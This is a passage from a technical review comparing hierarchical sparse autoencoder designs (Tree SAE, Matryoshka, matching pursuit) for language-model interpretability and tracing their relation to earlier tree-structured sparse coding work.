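These are Matryoshka prefix losses with the layers as prefixes. If the parent feature "starts with S" is in the first layer and its child "short" is in the second, the first layer's error rises when the parent fires only weakly on "short".

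*Tree SAE* also gives a proof that this loss keeps the parent's atom related to the child's concept. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosine similarities of the parent's and the child's atoms with the true direction of that concept, and suppose that the two atoms are nearly orthogonal. With the best activations, the ordinary loss is about

$$1-S_p^2-S_c^2,$$

which is zero if the child's atom matches the concept and the parent's atom has nothing to do with it. The loss for two layers is about

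$$2-2S_p^2-S_c^2,$$

which is 1 in that case. An unrelated parent is therefore no longer free.

However, the proof does not show that the parent stays general. The two-layer loss is lowest when $S_p=1$ and $S_c=0$, so the parent has taken over the child's concept and the child contributes nothing. *Tree SAE* acknowledges this outcome. In practice, inputs that contain the parent's concept without this child should prevent it, but the proof considers only one concept. The proof describes the same pull towards the child that causes feature hedging.

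A latent for "short" also bypasses the gate if it is attached directly to the root, because it can then fire whether or not the "starts with S" latent does. If the "short" latent is in the second layer, the first layer's loss still rewards the "starts with S" latent for firing. If both are in the first layer, neither the gate nor the loss protects the "starts with S" latent. This second case matters because the two-layer version allows 26 of the 32 active latents per input in the first layer and only 6 in the second.

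### Firing together is not enough

Researchers often search for a feature's parent by coverage, the share of the child's activations on which the candidate parent is also active. *Tree SAE* shows that a candidate can have perfect coverage even when its concept is unrelated to the child's.

In a two-layer network, latent 1343 fires mainly on words for time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Its children, as identified by coverage, include latent 7487, which represents Monday, and latent 15275, which fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". Latent 1343 is always active on those political words, but only faintly.

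A second kind of error comes from latents that fire very often. One latent was active on 20% of the test tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet it covered many specific latents perfectly. Choosing parents by highest coverage would have made this latent the parent of all of them.

Coverage is an especially weak test in a network with a gate. The gate guarantees that every child has perfect coverage with its assigned parent, even if the assignments are random.

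*Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction condition. It estimates the true direction $d_c^*$ of a child's concept by training a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires. The score of a pair is

$$S_{\text{res}}=\min\big(d_c^{*\top}d_c,\ d_c^{*\top}d_p\big),$$

the smaller of the two similarities between that direction and the atoms $d_c$ and $d_p$ of the child and the parent. A high score requires both atoms to help reconstruct the child's concept. The political latent had a much lower score with the time latent than the real time words did.

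The child's encoder row would be easier to obtain than a probe but is a poor substitute. The child has to detect what the parent does not already explain, so training makes this row nearly orthogonal to the parent's atom. Using the row would therefore give low scores even to correct pairs.

The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. Latent 4002 fires on word beginnings such as "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent number prefixes. Its atom was closer to the probe for Monday than the time latent's atom was, presumably because "Monday" begins with "Mon". Coverage rules it out, because a latent for number prefixes doesn't fire everywhere the Monday latent does.

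To compare autoencoders, *Tree SAE* samples 100 frequent latents from each, finds their children, and counts the pairs in which the parent's and child's atoms are both among the five most similar to the child's probe. Pairs from tree-structured networks passed this test far more often than pairs from Matryoshka, TopK or matching pursuit autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders use nearly the same loss, so the gate probably accounts for much of the difference. Even within the same network, reading the children from the tree worked slightly better than searching for them by coverage, though some pairs in the tree still failed.

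### Moving dead children

A gate can also keep a child from learning. If the parent is silent on the inputs that the child could explain, the child stays at zero and receives no gradient. *Tree SAE* deals with this by moving dead children to other parents during training. The procedure is:

1. For each possible parent, add up the training loss on the inputs where it fires. A large total means that the parent fires often or that its inputs are poorly reconstructed, so more children could help.
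2. Distribute the places for children one at a time. Each goes to the parent with the highest total per child, counting the new one.
3. Find the children that have been silent for more than 10 million tokens, and move them to parents that have fewer live children than step 2 gives them.

If three parents have loss totals of 12, 5 and 3, and there are six places for children, the parents receive 4, 1 and 1 places. Each child's share of the loss is then at least 3, the highest minimum possible. Many parliaments use the same rule, called the D'Hondt method, to allocate seats to parties. A latent must fire at least once in 50,000 tokens to qualify as a parent. The procedure runs every 3,000 steps at first and less often later.

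The rule selects places where reconstruction is poor, regardless of whether the concepts are related, and it never moves a child that fires. A child can therefore start firing under an unrelated parent and stay there, which may explain some of the bad pairs. Luo and colleagues' forest also reassigns latents that fire, and when they froze the assignments early, parents and children agreed less well.

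Halfway through training, all remaining dead latents move to the root, where no gate restricts them. This improves reconstruction but turns part of the tree back into an ordinary dictionary.

In a test with four layers, moving dead children reduced the share of dead latents to almost zero in every layer. Without this step, 8% of the latents in the third layer were dead. But *Tree SAE* also lists having more dead latents than other autoencoders as a limitation. This may be because the test used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents in every layer, while the main experiments used it only in the first, which gave better reconstruction but more dead latents. The paper suggests replacing the hard gate with a softer one, which would presumably allow some violations of the tree rule.

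### Choosing atoms one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* changes the encoder and stores no tree at all. Its matching pursuit autoencoder starts with the whole input as the remainder, then repeats three steps:

1. Find the atom with the largest inner product with the remainder.
2. Use that inner product as the atom's coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom times its coefficient from the remainder.

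After each round, the remainder is orthogonal to the atom just selected. If the network selects "dog" first, a later atom only has to represent what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. A child depends on its parent only through this order of selection, and nothing prevents the network from selecting the child without the parent. Researchers don't specify a tree, and training doesn't produce one they could read off.

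The method suits hierarchies in which parents and children are orthogonal but siblings may overlap, as corgis and greyhounds plausibly do. The synthetic tree in *From Flat to Hierarchical* has this structure, with 11 top-level features, three of which have three children each. When siblings did not overlap, plain and batch TopK autoencoders showed absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders avoided absorption in some runs, but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true features did not have. Matching pursuit recovered all the features and coefficients.

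It was still perfect when the correlation between siblings was 0.3, but only partly successful at 0.6. At 0.9, all the methods did badly. The networks differed in their limits on atoms as well as their encoders, since matching pursuit could use as many atoms as it needed while the others had to keep to a fixed average.

On four image models, matching pursuit explained more variance than the alternatives at the same number of active latents. Running it for more rounds never increased the error, whereas the error of TopK autoencoders could rise when they used more latents than in training. The language experiments were preliminary. They used a four-layer model of about a million parameters, trained on children's stories, and measured reconstruction and the overlap between atoms, not absorption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the network as a tool for studying certain structures, not as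 a better autoencoder.

### The comparison on GPT-2

*Tree SAE* compares its design with Matryoshka, matching pursuit and TopK autoencoders on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Each autoencoder had about 24,000 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. The average number of active latents ranged from 32 to 80, except for matching pursuit, which had only a maximum and could stop before reaching it.

The tree-structured networks were comparable to Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, and both were much better than TopK. Matching pursuit was clearly worse than TopK on these two measures. It had the best reconstruction, with the tree second, ahead of Matryoshka and TopK, but its latents were the hardest to describe.

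The tie between the tree and Matryoshka suggests that the loss they share accounts for most of the reduction in absorption. The gate seems to help more with showing which latents belong together. At other sizes, the tree did better than Matryoshka with about 6,000 latents and 8 active, and about equally well with 49,000 latents and 64 active. Testing a network with the same layers and limits but no gate would better separate the effects of the loss and the gate.

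Matching pursuit's poor result is surprising, since it recovered the synthetic tree perfectly. A small calculation, not from the papers, suggests that the stopping rule matters. It uses a parent of strength 1.5 and a child of strength 1.3, which are typical values in the synthetic data. The faithful dictionary has the atoms $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the absorbed one has $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$. The table gives the length of the remainder.

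| Atoms chosen | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 |

If only one atom is available for this pair, absorption is far better. If two are available, the faithful dictionary is better, because a combined atom with fixed proportions can't match strengths that vary. In the synthetic experiment, the network ran until the remainder was shorter than 0.05 or the set of chosen atoms stopped changing. On GPT-2, the number of atoms was capped, so an atom saved on one concept could be used for another.

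Overlap between unrelated features may also contribute. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features and varies how much those features overlap from sharing too few dimensions. As overlap increased, other autoencoders explained less of the variance, but matching pursuit explained more while recovering the true features less well. Its flexible encoder apparently uses accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction. The synthetic tree had few of these because only sibling features overlapped, but a language model's activations probably contain many.

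## Do the newer methods descend from the older ones, and can they be combined?

Calling the tree norm a precursor of today's hierarchical autoencoders could mean that the autoencoders' designers took the idea from the earlier papers, or only that the earlier papers contain a similar idea. Reference lists can only partly show which is true. A citation shows that researchers knew of a work but not that they used it, and they may know of work they don't cite.

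### Who cites whom

Chanin and colleagues cite two papers on structured sparsity, both in one sentence about future work. One is the longer paper by Jenatton and colleagues, and the other is a 2009 paper by Jacob, Obozinski and Vert, cited for the group lasso. The sentence appears in the November 2025 version of their paper, so it may be newer than the Matryoshka paper of March 2025.

The 2009 penalty builds the set of surviving atoms from whole groups, as do the other penalties Mairal and colleagues warned about. It can still express a hierarchy if the groups are {parent} and {parent, child}, because the child then survives only together with its parent. But for the parent-child pair analysed earlier, with weights of one, the penalty is 1.41 for both the faithful and the absorbed dictionary, the same as for the plain group lasso. A researcher who followed this citation would have removed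 the reward for full absorption without giving the faithful dictionary any advantage.

Bussmann and colleagues cite no work on structured sparsity, and nothing in their reference list is older than 2020. They name Matryoshka representation learning as their inspiration.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* has 146 references and goes back much further. It cites Olshausen and Field's 1990s papers on sparse coding, the original lasso paper, and the 1993 paper by Mallat and Zhang that introduced matching pursuit. It also cites Mairal and others on dictionary learning, and Gregor and LeCun on trained encoders, but not the same researchers' work on tree-structured sparsity. The closest reference is a 2009 paper on image restoration, cited only as an example of an application, whose method makes similar patches share atoms. Tolooshams and Ba, who co-wrote *From Flat to Hierarchical*, had already published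 on trained encoders for dictionary learning, so unfamiliarity with sparse coding can't explain the omission.

Muchane and colleagues based their design on Park's work on how language models represent categories. Luo and colleagues review related work from word embeddings to recent autoencoders, but don't discuss structured sparse coding. They conclude that methods for learning structure among features remain underexplored. *Tree SAE* cites none of the structured-sparsity papers and neither of these two recent designs.

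Plascencia, writing in September 2026, does cite Jenatton and colleagues as a "classical precedent" for the parent-child pairs in the experiment's data. Plascencia also notes that Jenatton and colleagues built the parent-child rule into the learning method, whereas the experiment builds it into the data to test whether an ordinary autoencoder learns it.

The documented influences on the newer designs therefore come mostly from outside the 2010–2012 work. Both the older and newer methods descend from 1990s sparse coding, which explains why they share so much mathematics. The tree rule looks like an independent rediscovery. The gate in *Tree SAE* imposes the same condition that Jenatton and colleagues wrote down in 2010, but nothing in the paper suggests that it came from their work.

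### Was the tree autoencoder the first?

*Tree SAE* claims to be the first sparse autoencoder designed to model hierarchical concepts directly within its set of features. This claim is hard to accept as worded, because Muchane and colleagues had published a design eleven months earlier, in June 2025, in which sublatents can fire only when their parents do.

The forest of Luo and colleagues, from February 2026, is a weaker counterexample because its links run between separate autoencoders. They also claim to be first, but only with a framework that uses their particular extra loss and their method of randomly replacing parents with children.

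*Tree SAE* seems to be the only one of these designs that combines in a single dictionary a gate, several possible levels and parents assigned during training.

### The two lines side by side

In the table, the first row describes the older line and the others describe the newer one.

| Design | What enforces the hierarchy | Who supplies the tree | How codes are computed | Dictionary size | What counts as success |
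|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree norm, 2010–2011 | penalty on the code | researcher chooses the shape, training fills it | repeated optimisation steps | 3 to 401 learned atoms | reconstruction, classification, inspection |
| Matryoshka | prefix losses | no tree; researcher sets the prefixes | one encoder pass | up to 65,536 | low absorption, isolated concepts, reconstruction |
| Small autoencoder under each latent | gate, plus a loss on the parents | researcher chooses the shape, training fills it | one pass, then a small one per active latent | 16 or 64 sublatents per parent | reconstruction, low absorption, less dependence on language |
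| Forest | extra loss, weakly | training, by similarity | one pass for each of four autoencoders | 2,048 to 16,384 each | parents that fire with their children, benchmark scores |
| Gated tree | gate, plus a loss for each layer | training, by moving dead latents | one pass, then the gate | 6,144 to 49,152 | low absorption, related parent-child pairs |
| Matching pursuit | order of selection, weakly | no tree | one atom at a time | 25 times the input dimension on image models | recovery of a known tree, reconstruction |

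The largest Matryoshka dictionary here is more than 160 times the size of the largest tree that Jenatton and colleagues learned. The last column matters at least as much, because even perfect scores on the measures used in the older work would not have shown that the older methods prevented absorption.

### Encoders trained for structured codes

Solving an optimisation problem for every input is too slow for billions of tokens, but an ordinary ReLU encoder is very close to one step of ISTA. Starting from a code of zeros, ISTA multiplies the input by the transposed dictionary and then soft-thresholds the result. If codes can't be negative, soft thresholding is the same as subtracting the threshold and applying ReLU. The autoencoder replaces the transposed dictionary with a trained matrix and the threshold with a trained offset.

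One could therefore replace the ReLU with the tree norm's one-pass shrinkage. Each Gemma 2 2B activation is a vector of 2,304 numbers, so encoding it with 65,536 latents takes about 151 million multiplications. With L2 norms, the shrinkage needs only a few operations per latent, so it would add almost no computation.

One step of ISTA is not enough when atoms overlap. Later steps compare the reconstruction with the input and correct the coefficients where overlapping atoms represent the same direction twice. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun kept a few of these steps and trained the matrices in them to give good codes quickly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* credits them with starting this approach, now called unrolling.

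In its original form, their network has a matrix with one entry for every pair of atoms. For 65,536 latents, that would be 4.3 billion entries, more than the number of parameters in Gemma 2 2B. A version that needs less computation decodes and encodes again at each step, which takes about 302 million multiplications. A few such steps would be feasible, though much slower than a single pass.

Two groups extended trained encoders to structured codes in 2012. Sprechmann, Bronstein and Sapiro, in *Learning Efficient Structured Sparse Models*, turned an algorithm for hierarchical sparse coding into a network with a fixed number of layers. They reported that it ran several orders of magnitude faster than standard optimisation, with little loss of performance.

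They also showed that the network can be trained to minimise the sparse coding objective directly, rather than to copy an optimiser's codes, and that the dictionary can be learned at the same time. This is close to a sparse autoencoder with a structured penalty, and it came eleven years before researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models. But the upper level of their hierarchy consists of groups and only the lower level consists of atoms, so no latent represents a general feature such as "starts with S".

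In their paper on fast approximations to structured sparse coding, Szlam, Gregor and LeCun instead send each input down a binary tree of decisions. Each leaf has a short list of atoms whose coefficients may be nonzero, and one multiplication by a precomputed matrix gives those coefficients. They learn the decisions, lists and atoms during training. Their object-recognition system processed 20 images of 321×481 pixels per second on a laptop and lost very little accuracy on three standard benchmarks.

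Their tree sorts inputs rather than atoms, so a leaf could include the atom for "short" and leave out the one for "starts with S". The 2012 results are good evidence that a network can compute structured codes quickly, but not that general atoms would fire where they should.

### Gates, clipping and fixed limits

The gate in *Tree SAE* and the tree norm both enforce the tree rule, but they give different results when a parent's input is weak and its child's is strong. Suppose the inputs are 0.3 for the parent and 2 for the child, with a threshold of 0.5. The parent falls below the threshold, so the gate turns the child off too, giving the code (0, 0). The tree norm keeps both, as in the earlier example, giving about (0.20, 1.01).

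This could help with dead latents. The factors in the shrinkage formula for L2 norms act as the softer gate that *Tree SAE* proposes, because they fall smoothly to zero instead of switching off. A strong child helps keep these factors positive, so it could continue learning even if its parent's input was weak.

Nonnegative codes undermine this guarantee, because clipping can leave a child active without its parent. The older proofs leave out only the case where the parent's input is exactly zero, which they treat as negligible. But training can produce this case, because an absorbed parent latent has the encoder row $s-h$, so its input on "short" is exactly zero.

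Tying the encoder to the decoder would block this route, because the parent's row would have to be $s$, whose first input on "short" is 1 whatever the child does. In the synthetic experiment of *From Flat to Hierarchical*, only the matching pursuit autoencoder had tied weights, which may partly explain why it avoided absorption. However, a tied encoder cannot correct for overlapping atoms in one pass, so it needs the extra steps again.

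TopK removes the shrinkage, so the guarantees for the tree norm no longer apply. A version that respects the tree would have to find the best set of $k$ latents in which every child has its parent, which is the problem Baraniuk worked on for wavelets in 1999. Suppose $k=2$ and the active latents are the parent at 0.3, the child at 2, and an unrelated root at 1.5. Ordinary TopK keeps the 2 and the 1.5. The tree version keeps the 2 and the 0.3, because the child can't stay without its parent, and drops the much more useful 1.5.

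A combined method would therefore need to allow more active latents, or count parents less toward the limit. *Tree SAE* avoids some of this competition by giving each layer a separate limit. It takes these limits from the average number of latents that a trained Matryoshka autoencoder used in each part of its dictionary.

### Finding a tree for tens of thousands of latents

Jenatton and colleagues could train 21 trees and keep the best. But with 65,536 latents, about 4.3 billion ordered pairs might be parent and child, so the links have to be found during training. Luo and colleagues found that it made little difference whether they matched latents by their encoder rows, their atoms or how often they fired together.

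That may not hold within a single dictionary that has already absorbed its general features. If "short" has fully absorbed "starts with S", the two latents never fire together on "short", and their encoder rows, $s-h$ and $h$, have a cosine similarity of −0.71. Matching by encoder rows or by firing would therefore reject a correct pair. Matching by atoms would find it, because the atoms $s$ and $s+h$ have a cosine similarity of +0.71.

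Chanin and colleagues suggest making use of this mismatch, by letting absorption happen and reading the hierarchy from it. Combined with the tree norm, the procedure could be:

1. Train an ordinary autoencoder.
2. Look for pairs of latents whose atoms are similar but whose encoder rows point away from each other.
3. Arrange these pairs in a tree, and train a new autoencoder with the tree norm from the beginning.

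They caution that an encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons, so step 2 would produce some false pairs. Counting them in a toy model with known parents would take little compute.

A harder problem is that concepts often have several parents. "Short" starts with S and is also an adjective, but a tree allows it only one parent. Suppose "short" sits below "starts with S", while "adjective" is a separate root, and all three directions are orthogonal with strength 1. With L∞ norms and weights of one, the faithful code has a penalty of 3. If the atom for "short" absorbs the adjective direction, the penalty falls to $1.41+1.41$, or about 2.83. The tree therefore protects "starts with S" from being absorbed, but not "adjective". The same happens with L2 norms, where the penalty falls from 3.41 to 3.15.

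Zhao and colleagues' penalty allows a feature to have several parents, but the one-pass shrinkage does not. A Matryoshka prefix loss also allows several parents, because it discourages the absorption of any general feature in an earlier prefix, however many of those features are parents of "short".

### Would the older work have saved effort?

The older work probably would have helped the newer methods in some respects. Jenatton and colleagues had stated the tree rule, found a fast way to impose it smoothly and noticed that clipping could break it. Their topic tree also had stopwords at its root, an early sign that the most common atom need not be the most general concept. *Tree SAE* later found the same problem in GPT-2.

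But the older researchers were solving a different problem. They chose the shape of a small tree themselves, and they didn't count it as a failure when an atom missed some cases of its concept. Absorption was named in September 2024, and the Matryoshka paper appeared within six months, with a change to the loss that needs no tree and only one encoder pass. If Bussmann and colleagues had started from the tree norm, they would have had to find a tree, handle concepts with several parents, and probably build a slower encoder, so it's doubtful that they would have reached a solution sooner. The older work is more likely to have saved time for *Tree SAE*, which rebuilt the tree rule as a hard gate and then had to work around the dead latents that the gate produced.
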